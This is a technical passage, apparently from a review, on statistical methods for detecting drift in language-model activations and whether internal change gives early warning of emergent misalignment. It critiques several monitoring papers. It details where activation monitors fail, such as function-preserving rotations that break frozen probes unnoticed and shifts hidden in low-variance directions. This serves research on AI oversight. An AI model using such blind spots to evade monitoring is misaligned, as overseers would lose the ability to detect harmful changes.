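For example, suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1, an update shifts the mean by a distance of 0.5, and the tester has 500 unpaired vectors from each version. The squared shift is 0.25, and the null standard deviation of its estimate is $\sqrt{8 \times 4096}/500$, or 0.36. The squared shift is therefore only about 0.7 standard deviations, and a test at the 5% level has about 17% power.

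If the tester knows seven dimensions that contain the whole shift and discards the rest, the null standard deviation drops to 0.015, the signal rises to 16.7, and the test almost always rejects. If the tester knows the exact direction of the shift, comparing average scores along it gives an expected z-score of 0.5 divided by $\sqrt{2/500}$, or 7.9. MMD squares the shift, so the figure comparable to 16.7 is 44.

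The signal falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the sample has to grow roughly as $\sqrt{d}$ to compensate. The tester would need about 1,830 vectors per side to reach 80% power with all 4,096 dimensions, compared with 64 for a test along the right direction.

Ramdas and colleagues show that when every direction has the same variance, no test can guarantee more power than MMD against all shifts of a given length. Tests lose power because the direction of the shift is unknown, and estimating it from the same data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the tester computes the difference in means from half of each sample and tests the other half along that direction. Noise in 4,096 coordinates makes the estimated difference about 5.7 long, although the true shift is only 0.5 long. The estimated direction is therefore typically about 85° from the true one, and the expected z-score on the held-out half is 0.5,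 compared with 7.9 when all the data are tested along the true direction. A linear classifier trained on these samples would have much the same problem.

### When a few directions carry most of the variance

Real activations don't vary equally in every direction. Typically a few directions vary far more than the rest, so the number of entries overstates how many dimensions matter. One way to count them is the effective dimension,

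$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)},$$

which equals $d$ when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction carries everything.

Suppose 16 of the 4,096 directions have a variance of 230 each and the others have a variance of 0.1 each. These numbers are invented, but the total variance is about the same as before. The effective dimension is then about 20. If an update moves the mean by half a standard deviation along one of the 16 high-variance directions, the signal is 11 null standard deviations, and the test easily detects the shift.

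A change in a low-variance direction is much harder to detect with the full-vector statistic. A shift of 0.5 there is large compared with that direction's standard deviation of 0.32, and a test along that direction would give a z-score of 25. In the full-vector statistic, however, the high-variance directions add so much noise that the signal is only 0.05 standard deviations. A low effective dimension therefore helps only if the change is in the directions that already vary a lot.

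Pairing the vectors by prompt changes which directions have high variance, because the test then uses the covariance of the differences between versions. A direction that mostly encodes the prompt's topic may then have low variance. The differences still have thousands of entries, and the same formula gives the resulting loss of power.

### What distances leave out

A Gaussian kernel is guaranteed to detect any change only with enough data, and in thousands of dimensions the amount needed can far exceed what is available. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) still uses the standard set-up, a Gaussian kernel with a median bandwidth, to monitor embeddings.

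The difficulty is that random vectors in many weakly dependent dimensions are all about equally far apart. With 4,096 independent normal coordinates of variance 1, the squared distance between two vectors averages 8,192 with a standard deviation of 181, so nearly every pair is between 88 and 93 apart. Let $v_P$ and $v_Q$ be the average variances per coordinate before and after an update, and $m$ the average squared difference in means. Divided by the number of dimensions, the squared distance is close to

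- $2v_P$ for two reference vectors,
- $2v_Q$ for two new vectors,
- $v_P + v_Q + m$ for one of each.

If two distributions have the same mean and total variance, the average squared distance between points is the same within each sample and between the two samples. In high dimensions, any kernel that depends only on distance then gives almost the same similarity to every pair. Correlations between coordinates affect how widely the distances scatter around that average, which is a much weaker signal.

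*Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) analyzes permutation tests based on MMD with Gaussian and Laplace kernels, and on energy distance, a close relative of MMD that uses Euclidean distances directly. If the sample size grows, but much more slowly than the dimension, these tests have no more power against a change that preserves means and total variance than their false positive rate. They can therefore miss changes in the variance of individual coordinates when increases in some cancel decreases in others. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) reach a similar conclusion about energy distance in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*.

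In one of Zhu and Shao's simulations, the reference vectors are lists of independent coin flips. In the new vectors, coordinates come in groups of three, and the third is 1 exactly when the first two agree. Every coordinate, and every pair of coordinates, has the same distribution as before, but any two members of a group now determine the third. With samples of 70 and 30 vectors, none of the distance-based tests had useful power to detect this change. Fine-tuning could plausibly cause a similar change in a language model by linking two features that used to vary independently, such as the topic of a question and the confidence of the answer.

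Replacing Euclidean distance with the sum of absolute differences partly helps. Zhu and Shao show that the resulting test can detect changes in the distributions of individual coordinates even when their means and variances stay the same. It misses changes that affect only the dependence between coordinates. Chakraborty and Zhang build the distance from small groups of coordinates. Their test can detect changes within a group, but the user has to choose the groups.

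Gao and Shao (2021) prove in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that MMD can still detect differences in covariances and higher-order features in high dimension when the sample is large enough relative to the dimension. Five hundred prompts and 4,096 dimensions are probably closer to Zhu and Shao's setting, but their theory assumes that coordinates are only weakly dependent, which is doubtful for activations. In the example with 16 loud directions, squared distances vary by about 32% instead of 2%, so MMD could respond to changes in the distribution's shape along those directions, though the quiet directions would still contribute almost nothing.

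### Reducing the dimensions

The obvious remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before testing. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results depending on how one represents the samples. The choice of reduction therefore also determines which changes the test can find.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a sample varies most. The tester fits it on reference vectors, keeps the top few components and projects both samples onto them. This works well for changes in high-variance directions. In the example above, though, the top 16 components keep 90% of the variance but none of the shift, which lies in low-variance directions.

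The vectors used to fit the PCA components should not be reused as the reference sample. Five hundred vectors span at most 499 directions around their mean, so the components fitted to them capture all their variation. If every direction has equal variance, new vectors from the unchanged model have only about 12% of their squared length in those components. A test that kept all the components would therefore report a large change even though the model was the same. Fitting PCA on a separate batch of old activations prevents this.

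Another option is to test each coordinate separately and correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number, so with 4,096 coordinates a p-value must be below 0.000012 to be significant, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.4. In the equal-variance example, this works well if the whole shift is in one coordinate, because the expected z-score there is 7.9. If the shift is spread evenly over seven coordinates, the power falls to just under half. If it is spread evenly over all 4,096, each coordinate has an expected z-score of 0.12 and the test is nearly useless. Separate tests also miss any change that affects only the dependence between coordinates.

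In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to detect changes in the data that a machine-learning system receives. Two-sample tests did best after a pre-trained classifier had reduced the dimension, which suggests that a reduction works best when it keeps what a task needs. A ten-class classifier turns each input into ten numbers, so a tester would have to correct for ten tests instead of thousands. However, the tests cannot detect any change that the classifier ignores.

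A tester who checks seven trait directions needs a z-score of about 2.7 on at least one of them. In the equal-variance example, this threshold gives 80% power if one of the directions is within about 63° of the shift. That condition should be easy to meet with a well-chosen direction, but a random one would almost never meet it. A later section covers the evidence on how well real trait directions line up with harmful updates.

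### Whitening and learned kernels

Whitening keeps all the directions but divides each by its standard deviation, so quiet and loud directions count equally. The table gives the signal, in null standard deviations, for the two shifts in the example with 16 loud directions.

| What the test uses | Shift of 0.5 in a quiet direction | Shift of half a standard deviation in a loud direction |
|---|---|---|
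| All directions, unscaled | 0.05 | 11 |
| Top 16 components | 0 | 11 |
| All directions, whitened | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Only the direction that moved | 442 | 44 |

Whitening makes a shift in low-variance directions detectable, but it makes a shift in high-variance directions hard to detect, because each of the thousands of low-variance directions now adds as much noise as a high-variance one. It also magnifies harmless changes in low-variance directions, possibly including rounding differences between number formats.

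Whitening is also difficult because it requires the covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 dimensions. Hotelling's test, the multivariate t-test, whitens with an estimate from the two samples. Ramdas and colleagues explain that this estimate has no inverse when there are too few vectors, and that the test's power drops towards its false positive rate as the dimension approaches the sample size. Scaling each coordinate by its own standard deviation is much easier, but it ignores correlations. If the model's old checkpoint is still available, it is better to estimate the covariance from a large separate set of prompts. Many tokens from a few prompts are a poor substitute because tokens from the same prompt are not independent.

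Some tests learn a direction or kernel from the data to find the right comparison. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) projects both samples onto one learned direction and obtains the p-value by permutation. In simulations with 50 and 150 vectors, this test had more power than energy distance when the data were mixtures of normal distributions. Energy distance did better when the means were equal and the variances differed, until the dimension was high enough for both tests to reach full power.

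Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, train a small set of Gaussian kernels. During training, the kernels move towards regions where the new sample has more or fewer points than expected from the reference sample. Their weighted sum estimates the log of the density ratio, which is used to compute the test statistic. The method, called SPARKER, found significant anomalies in spaces with thousands of dimensions using a handful of kernels.

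SPARKER uses few kernels because a more flexible model also fits random fluctuations better. This makes the statistic larger when nothing has changed, so a real anomaly has to exceed a higher threshold. To find that threshold, the tester repeats the whole training procedure on many resampled datasets without anomalies, which takes a lot of computation. SPARKER is designed for rare, local anomalies, so it would probably work better for an update that greatly changes the activations for a few prompts than for one that slightly changes them for all prompts.

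### Zero-Direction Probing

*Zero-Direction Probing* (Pandey, 2025) proposes monitoring directions in which the original model's activations never vary. Because there is no noise in these directions, even a tiny movement along them would reveal a change. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

Let $H$ be a matrix with one original activation per row, and let the columns of $V_0$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the unused directions, so that $HV_0 = 0$. If $\hat H$ holds the updated model's activations, the main drift score is

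$$\frac{\|\hat H V_0\|_F^2}{\|\hat H\|_F^2},$$

the share of the activations' total squared length that lies in directions the original model left unused. It is zero for the original activations. A random update would put only about $k/d$ of its own squared length there, but without background noise that could be enough.

Such directions may not exist in practice. With 500 activations in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,596 directions look unused only because the sample is too small. Another 500 activations from the same model would appear to leak into them, so the score could be high even if the model hasn't been updated. With many more activations than dimensions, there may be no direction with exactly zero variance. Pandey's method uses a cut-off to decide which directions count as unused, but those just below it still carry some noise.

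Pandey derives the alarm threshold by assuming that the entries of $\hat H$ are independent normal variables with equal variance. Under that assumption, about $k/d$ of the squared length would lie in the unused directions even without an update, which contradicts the premise that they are unused. With 100 unused directions out of 4,096 and 10,000 activations, the threshold is about 2.5%. An update that raised the share from zero to 1% would not trigger the alarm, although the method is meant to detect such changes.

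The conclusion of one theorem is also too strong. Let $G = (\hat H - H)^\top(\hat H - H)$, whose eigenvalues measure how much the activations changed in different directions. Pandey correctly shows that the leakage $\|\hat H V_0\|_F^2$ lies between $k$ times the smallest eigenvalue and $k$ times the largest. Large leakage therefore implies that the largest eigenvalue is large, so the activations changed substantially in at least one direction. Pandey instead concludes that the smallest eigenvalue must be large, but if an update moves activations along only one unused direction, it causes leakage even though the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

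A theorem about outputs assumes that moving an activation in an unused direction does not affect the model's predictions. This may not hold, because later layers still have weights for those directions, and those weights could have a large effect once activations move that way. If the assumption holds, leakage into unused directions would not on its own change what the original later layers produce, so an alarm caused by leakage would not be evidence that the model's behaviour had changed.

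The threshold is the easiest part to fix. A tester could identify the quiet directions from one large batch of prompts, measure the leakage on several fresh batches from the unchanged model, and set the alarm threshold above the usual range. The threshold would no longer be calibration-free, but the measurements would show whether the original model really leaves those directions unused.

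## The same model in different internal coordinates

Any test that compares old activations directly with new ones assumes that each coordinate means the same thing in both versions of the model. A function-preserving reparameterization breaks this assumption by changing the weights in a way that alters the model's internal coordinates but none of its outputs. The test can then report drift in a model that behaves exactly as before.

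### Why a rotated transformer gives the same outputs

Many current language models normalise the residual stream with RMSNorm before each layer reads it. RMSNorm rescales a vector of $d$ entries to a standard length,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,x}{\|x\|}.$$

A rotation is a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, which preserves all lengths and angles. The argument also covers reflections. Since $\|Qx\| = \|x\|$, rotating before or after normalising gives the same result: $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$.

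Each attention or feed-forward block reads the normalised stream through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, performs some nonlinear computation $\sigma$, and writes the result back through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\big).$$

Now suppose the stream carries $Qx$ instead of $x$. Replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. The new reading matrix undoes the rotation, so $\sigma$ receives the same numbers as before, and the new writing matrix rotates the result:

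$$\tilde F(Qx) = QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\big) = Q\,F(x).$$

Adding this to the stream gives $Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x))$, so the next block also receives a rotated version of its old input. If the embedding matrix supplies rotated starting vectors and the final output matrix undoes the rotation, the model gives every possible next token the same score as before.

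*SliceGPT* (2024) proves this for whole transformers. In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and rotating before that step gives a different result from rotating after it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that folding the gains into the next reading matrix before rotating solves this problem.

Every layer has to use the same $Q$, because the residual stream sums contributions from all layers. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters. One shared rotation left the model's predictions essentially unchanged, while a separate random rotation for each matrix changed them significantly.

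Older models often use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry. This removes the vector's component along the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so the rotation has to leave that direction fixed. This restriction is small, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters and fixing one direction removes only 4,095 of them. *SliceGPT* shows how to rewrite a LayerNorm model as an equivalent RMSNorm model, after which any rotation works.

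Coordinates inside a layer can change too. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the original transformer design, rotating an attention head's queries and keys together leaves the model's output unchanged, because the head uses only their inner products. The output also stays the same if one rotates the head's values and the output matrix undoes the rotation, or if one reorders the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. Tests on these internal vectors therefore have the same problem as tests on the residual stream.

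### A quarter turn in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two entries, a frozen probe reads the first one, and the model's output is twice the first entry minus the second. Someone then rotates the activations by 90 degrees, so $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$, and changes the output weights from (2, −1) to (1, 2) to keep the output the same. The example omits normalisation, which would divide the old and new vectors by the same amount.

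| Prompt | Old activation | New activation | Probe score, old → new | Output, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 → 0 | 4 → 4 |
| B | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 3 → −1 | 5 → 5 |
| C | (4, −1) | (1, 4) | 4 → 1 | 9 → 9 |
| Average | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 → 0 | 6 → 6 |

The average probe score falls from 3 to 0, although the outputs are the same. The distances between prompts also stay the same. A and B are 1.41 apart before and after the turn, and C is 2.24 from each of them.

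With more prompts, the two-sample tests would also detect a large change. If the activations scatter around these averages with variance 1 in each coordinate, the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 is 0.63. For two distributions of this shape, it could not exceed 0.67, however far apart they were. The best possible classifier would correctly identify which version an activation came from 98% of the time.

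A rotation can also break a frozen probe without triggering these tests. If the activations are distributed equally in all directions around zero, rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. MMD and a classifier would then find no difference between unpaired samples, even though the probe would be reading the wrong direction.

### When coordinates really change

A change of coordinates is least concerning after short fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint. LoRA normally leaves the embedding matrix frozen, so the vectors that enter the residual stream stay fixed and an exact rotation of the whole stream is impossible. Full fine-tuning could in principle produce one, but it would have to change every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream in a coordinated way, and the rotation would not improve performance.

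Weights can still drift a little during training in directions that don't affect performance. Plain gradient descent doesn't push them that way, but the optimiser Adam can, because it rescales each weight's update separately. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) found that such directions made up 38% to 86% of Adam's updates in a simplified residual network without nonlinearities. Adding a nonlinearity removed the freedom to rotate one layer relative to the next, leaving at most a single change of coordinates shared by all layers.

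The evidence on frozen probes is mostly consistent with this. Tsatsos's probes kept working in models distilled from a stronger one, but those models started from the same base model the probes were trained on. There would be no reason to expect a student trained from random initialization to share the base model's coordinates.

Some compression methods rotate a model's activations deliberately. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates the residual stream to remove unusually large values before storing its numbers in 4 bits, and absorbs the rotation into the weights. *DartQuant* (2025) adds further rotations inside the layers. The rotation doesn't affect the outputs, although the rounding that follows can. Duan's finding that probes survive quantization would not carry over to a model rotated this way. However, the engineer knows the rotation $Q$ and can replace each probe direction $w$ with $Qw$, which gives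 the same scores because $(Qw)\cdot(Qx) = w\cdot x$.

### Separately trained models

Old and new coordinates are least likely to match when a model is retrained from scratch. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start. He used sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If two copies share coordinates, an autoencoder trained on one should reconstruct the other's activations well.

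The autoencoder reconstructed the other copy's activations poorly. Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation, and it was negative from the third layer onwards. McCann then used one batch of text to fit a single rotation between the two copies, and applied it before the autoencoder. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were about as large as random ones. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is 32.00.

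McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. The evidence that the coordinates differ is strong, but the evidence that a rotation is the only difference is much weaker. If it were the only difference, undoing it should make each feature fire on the same text in both models. Undoing it raised the average correlation between firing patterns from close to zero to only 0.25–0.44.

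High explained variance is also easier to achieve than it seems. In a much smaller model that McCann trained on matching brackets, an autoencoder reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as real activations. A good score after alignment may therefore mean only that the rotation lined up the highest-variance directions.

A model's internal coordinates can also change during a single long training run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run, the early autoencoder's explained variance fell from 0.91 to −0.86, and a rotation brought it back to 0.73. The rotation was equivalent to turning every direction by about 44 degrees. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and the first checkpoint is from very early in training. Between two later checkpoints of the bracket model, explained variance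 stayed at 0.90 or above without any alignment.

### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

One remedy is to use only quantities that a rotation can't change. Let $X$ be a matrix with one prompt's activation per row. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the inner product of every pair of activations, and rotating the activations by $Q$ leaves it unchanged because $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XX^\top$. Conversely, Karasan (2026) notes in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that if two sets of activations have the same inner products, one is a rotation of the other.

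Representational similarity analysis (RSA) runs the same prompts through both versions, computes the distance between every pair of prompts in each, and correlates the two lists of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead. If $X_c$ and $Y_c$ are the old and new activations after subtracting their averages, then with $K = X_cX_c^\top$ and $L = Y_cY_c^\top$,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|},$$

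where $\langle K, L\rangle$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA is 1 if the activations differ only by a rotation, an overall scaling or a constant offset.

Both methods need the same prompts in both versions. With unpaired samples, a tester can compare the distributions of pairwise distances within each sample, or the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices. Rotations don't affect these either, but a tester learns much less from them about what changed.

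Methods that ignore rotations can miss changes that affect the model's outputs. In the two-dimensional example, if the activations rotate but the output weights stay at (2, −1), the outputs change from 4, 5 and 9 to −2, −5 and −2. The distances between prompts stay the same, so RSA and CKA would detect no change.

CKA also misses a constant offset because it subtracts the averages. *Narrow Finetuning* found this kind of shift in models trained on narrow data. RSA with Euclidean distances misses the offset too, but RSA with cosine distances can detect it because cosine distances depend on angles measured from the origin.

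Another weakness of CKA is that high-variance directions dominate it. In the previous section's example with 16 high-variance directions, an update could scramble the other 4,080, and with enough prompts CKA would still be above 0.9999.

### Aligning first, or testing only the outputs

The second remedy, which McCann used, is to rotate the new activations to match the old ones as closely as possible and then run any test. This is called Procrustes alignment. It chooses the rotation $R$ that minimises $\|YR - X\|_F$, the square root of the summed squared differences. If the singular value decomposition of $Y^\top X$ is $USV^\top$, then $R = UV^\top$. The difference that remains after alignment is the Procrustes distance. In the two-dimensional example, the method would find the quarter turn exactly, so this distance would be zero.

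In high dimensions, Procrustes alignment can fit noise. For two unrelated sets of 500 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with equal variance in every direction, the best rotation removes about 97% of the squared distance between the sets. This happens because the vectors in each set are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a rotation can closely align one set with the other. A tester should therefore fit the rotation on one set of prompts, preferably with many more prompts than dimensions, and run the test on another set.

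Alignment also hides any harmful rotation, as RSA does. More flexible maps, such as the unrestricted linear maps used to repair stale probes, can hide even more changes.

The remaining option is to test the outputs instead, with the methods for text or log-probabilities described earlier. This avoids false alarms from function-preserving changes, but it misses internal changes that have not yet affected behaviour.

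Using several of these together can help. If raw MMD shows a large change but the outputs and distances are the same, the likely cause is a change of coordinates. If the distances are the same but the outputs differ, possible causes include an uncompensated rotation and a change in later layers.

### From a similarity score to a test

We can't tell whether a CKA of 0.95 indicates drift without knowing what values to expect when nothing of interest has changed. Running one deterministic model twice on the same prompts gives a CKA of exactly 1, so with that baseline any update would count as drift. The CKA values after several harmless updates give a more useful null distribution.

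A common permutation test for RSA looks for similarity between two representations rather than drift. It shuffles the prompts in one of the distance matrices and checks whether the real correlation is higher than the correlations after shuffling. The null hypothesis is that the representations are unrelated, so rejecting it shows that the old and new models have something in common, which is almost certain after an update.

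Duderstadt, Helm and Priebe (2023), in *Comparing Foundation Models using Data Kernels*, developed a test that avoids coordinates and also has a null distribution. It works as follows:

1. Embed the same documents with both models. For each model, link every document to its $k$ nearest neighbours, measured by inner product. The resulting graph is the "data kernel", and rotating the embeddings doesn't change it.
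2. Treat the first graph as random. Each document has a hidden position, and the probability of a link between two documents is the inner product of their positions. Estimate these positions from the graph.
3. Simulate a new graph from the estimated positions. Embed the simulated and original graphs jointly, so that they share coordinates, and record how far apart each document's two positions are.
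4. Repeat the simulation many times to get a null distribution for each document.
5. Embed the two models' real graphs jointly. A document's p-value is the share of simulated distances that are larger than its real one.

This is a bootstrap test, meaning it gets its null distribution by simulating from a model fitted to the data. It produces a p-value for each document instead of one for the whole sample, so the tester can see which documents the models represent differently.

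Duderstadt and colleagues trained two small BERT language models from random starts on encyclopedia entries, leaving the entries about plants out of one model's training data. They compared the models on 10,000 documents with $k = 64$. Documents about plants tended to have lower p-values than others, as did documents about the related topics of animals and natural places, even though the test was not set up to look for plants.

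The null distribution comes from pairs of graphs simulated from the same positions, which differ by chance even though two copies of one model give identical graphs. The test therefore allows some change, but the amount depends on the graph model rather than on how much a harmless update would change the embeddings. Duderstadt and colleagues also don't report a comparison between two models trained on the same data from different random starts, which would show how much of the difference comes from the random start alone.

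With 10,000 p-values, a tester has to correct for multiple comparisons or look for patterns across topics. The method is also slow, because each simulation requires decomposing a large matrix.

### A reference that depends on the coordinates

A null distribution can depend on the choice of coordinates. Karasan studied this in parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components reflect real structure. The method shuffles each column of the data independently, which preserves each coordinate's distribution but destroys the correlations between coordinates. It then keeps the leading components whose variance is larger than in the shuffled data.

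Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1. The principal components have the same variances. Shuffling the values within each column changes these variances very little, so the first component's variance isn't clearly larger than its shuffled value, and the method keeps no components. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees leaves the component variances at 9 and 1, but each coordinate now has a variance of 5 and the two are correlated. Shuffling removes the correlation, leaving both components with variances of about 5. The first component's original variance of 9 is well above that, so the method keeps it.

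Karasan tested this on five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, using rotations that left their outputs unchanged apart from tiny rounding errors. The cleanest experiment covered 1,200 passages of text and four RMSNorm models. The rotation left the variances of the principal components the same, yet a different number of components was kept for 1,141 passages.

The changes were usually small. Across all the main comparisons, the median count was 39 before the rotation and 37 after it. But Karasan used the components to decide whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and in the median comparison, rotating the model changed 26% of these decisions. Repeating the shuffle with a different random seed and no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions. Two alternative scores based on inner products were unaffected by rotation and distinguished the passages about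 as well.

Karasan proves that no reference built from the activations alone can simultaneously preserve every coordinate's distribution, remove the correlations and behave consistently under all rotations, so more shuffles would not solve the problem.

This doesn't undermine the permutation tests used for drift, because they swap the labels "reference" and "new" between whole vectors and never mix the entries of different vectors. Rotating both samples together preserves all distances, so an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel gives the same statistic for each reshuffle of the labels as it did before the rotation, and therefore the same p-value. In the quarter-turn example, only the new sample rotates. If the test rejects, it is correct that the distributions differ, but this doesn't show that the model's function has changed.

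Some tests give different answers when both samples are rotated in the same way. A rotation can spread a shift in one coordinate over all of them, which leaves separate tests of each coordinate with almost no power to detect it. Scaling each coordinate by its own standard deviation also depends on the coordinates, as do random forests, which split on one coordinate at a time. A good check is to apply a random function-preserving rotation to the reference model and rerun the entire analysis, because any result that changes can't be a property of what the model computes.

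### "The Geometric Canary"

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) makes the strongest claims for a distance-based drift monitor. Its monitor, Shesha, is a form of RSA. Shesha computes the cosine distances between all pairs of prompts in each version of the model, and its drift score is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Raju reports that Shesha gives earlier warning than CKA in 73% of models and raises about a sixth as many false alarms as Procrustes.

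For the early-warning test, Raju injected increasing amounts of random noise into 26 sentence embedding models, rather than using real updates, and recorded when each drift score passed 5%. Shesha passed it first in 19 models and tied with CKA in the other seven. But the two scores have different scales, and Shesha's was higher at nearly every noise level. With a shared threshold, the higher score will cross it first, whether or not it is better at separating real changes from harmless ones.

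Procrustes passed 5% at an average noise level of 0.040, much earlier than Shesha (0.123) or CKA (0.136). Raju counts this against Procrustes because many of its alarms came when the model's accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. The main text gives a false alarm rate of 44% for Procrustes and 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA, while a figure caption gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha. The rate for Procrustes is about six times Shesha's in both places, but a higher threshold for Procrustes would have reduced its false alarms.

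The two claims also conflict somewhat. At a noise level of 0.10, Shesha's average score was 5.4%, just above the threshold, and accuracy had fallen by only 0.4%. An alarm at that point counts as early warning in the first experiment but would be a false alarm by the standard of the second.

A fairer comparison gives each method its own threshold. Raju did this for models altered with LoRA, and the AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. At a false positive rate of 5%, Shesha detected 90.2% of the changes and Procrustes 85.4%. In the noise experiment, the three scores' rank correlations with the loss of accuracy were also close, between 0.927 and 0.937.

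Raju's explanation for Shesha's advantage doesn't fit the score used in these experiments. He argues that CKA and Procrustes miss some changes because, unlike Shesha, they are insensitive to rotations. Rotations do affect another version of Shesha, which splits a single model's coordinates into two halves and compares the distances in each. But the drift score uses distances between whole vectors, which rotations don't change. Shesha probably gives higher readings because it uses ranks and cosine distances, which give less weight to the few directions with the most variance.

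Raju also compared 23 pairs of models, which he describes as base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The average drift was 25.1% under Shesha and 12.9% under CKA. He presents this as nearly twice the sensitivity, but a larger number is not evidence of a better detector without a null distribution for each score.

One of the 23 pairs happens to compare Pythia-1B with a version trained separately on a deduplicated copy of the same data, with no instruction tuning. This pair had the lowest drift of all on CKA and Procrustes and the second lowest on Shesha, at 10.6%. By these measures, the two separately trained models were more alike than most pairs of a base model and its fine-tuned version.

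## Does internal change come before visible behaviour change?

An alarm based on activations is most useful if it goes off while the model still behaves well, because developers then have time to stop the training or examine the model more closely. The argument for this kind of early warning has four premises:

- Harmful training changes activations in ways that harmless training does not.
- A monitor can detect the change before behaviour changes.
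- Bad behaviour usually follows.
- Tests on the model's outputs would not have detected the change just as early.

There is fairly good evidence that harmful training causes distinctive internal changes. The evidence on whether these changes come before visible behaviour change is much weaker, and few studies compare tests on activations with a sensitive test on outputs.

### Three meanings of "before"

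"Before" can mean earlier in a training run. The lead time is then the step at which behaviour crosses some threshold minus the step at which the alarm goes off. If the alarm goes off at step 40 and the misalignment rate crosses its threshold at step 60, the lead time is 20 steps.

"Before" can also mean at a smaller share of harmful training data. Researchers train several models on different mixtures, then compare the smallest share at which the test detects an internal change with the smallest share that produces measurable misbehaviour. This comparison doesn't show which comes first within a single training run. The test may also detect a change in a model that was trained on a small share and never misbehaves.

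Finally, an evaluator may detect internal change before behaviour change because the internal test can need fewer samples. As calculated earlier, 64 prompts per side can be enough for a test on probe scores. An evaluator needs roughly 1,600 judged answers per model to distinguish, with 80% power, a misalignment rate of 0.68% from one of 0.07%, the rates in the replication that Kaplan cites. An internal monitor could therefore give an earlier warning even if activations and behaviour changed at the same time.

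### Behaviour can seem unchanged because the test is weak

All three comparisons depend on how sensitive the behavioural test is. Kaplan recommends that anyone who reports no change also state how large a change the test could have missed. If none of 30 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. If none of 400 is misaligned, the upper limit is 0.7%.

The choice of measure matters as well as the number of answers. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured the behaviour of Qwen2.5-14B in two ways. One was the usual method, in which a second model judges free answers. The other was a margin, the average log-probability of some prepared misaligned answers minus that of matching aligned ones:

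$$M = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_i \big[\log p(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^- \mid q_i)\big],$$

where $B$ is the set of prompts, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the misaligned and aligned answers to prompt $q_i$. The margin can rise long before the model ever writes a misaligned answer.

Nadaf calculated how much the first training step would raise the margin for each prompt. The calculated increase was slightly larger for insecure code than for the same code with an educational framing, and it was larger in 69% of prompt groups. These increases also correlated with how far each group's margin moved in later training, at 0.77 to 0.80 up to step 375. The judged answers did not separate the two datasets even at the end of training. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version, which is the opposite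 of the expected order.

The margin, which is a measure of the model's outputs, had already moved by step 20, the first measurement after the first step. Relying on the judge alone would make the early signal seem to come long before any difference in behaviour. The first-step signal would also make a poor alarm on its own, because it mostly reflects which prompts are easy to move, and ordinary chat data pushed the margin in the misaligned direction more strongly than insecure code did.

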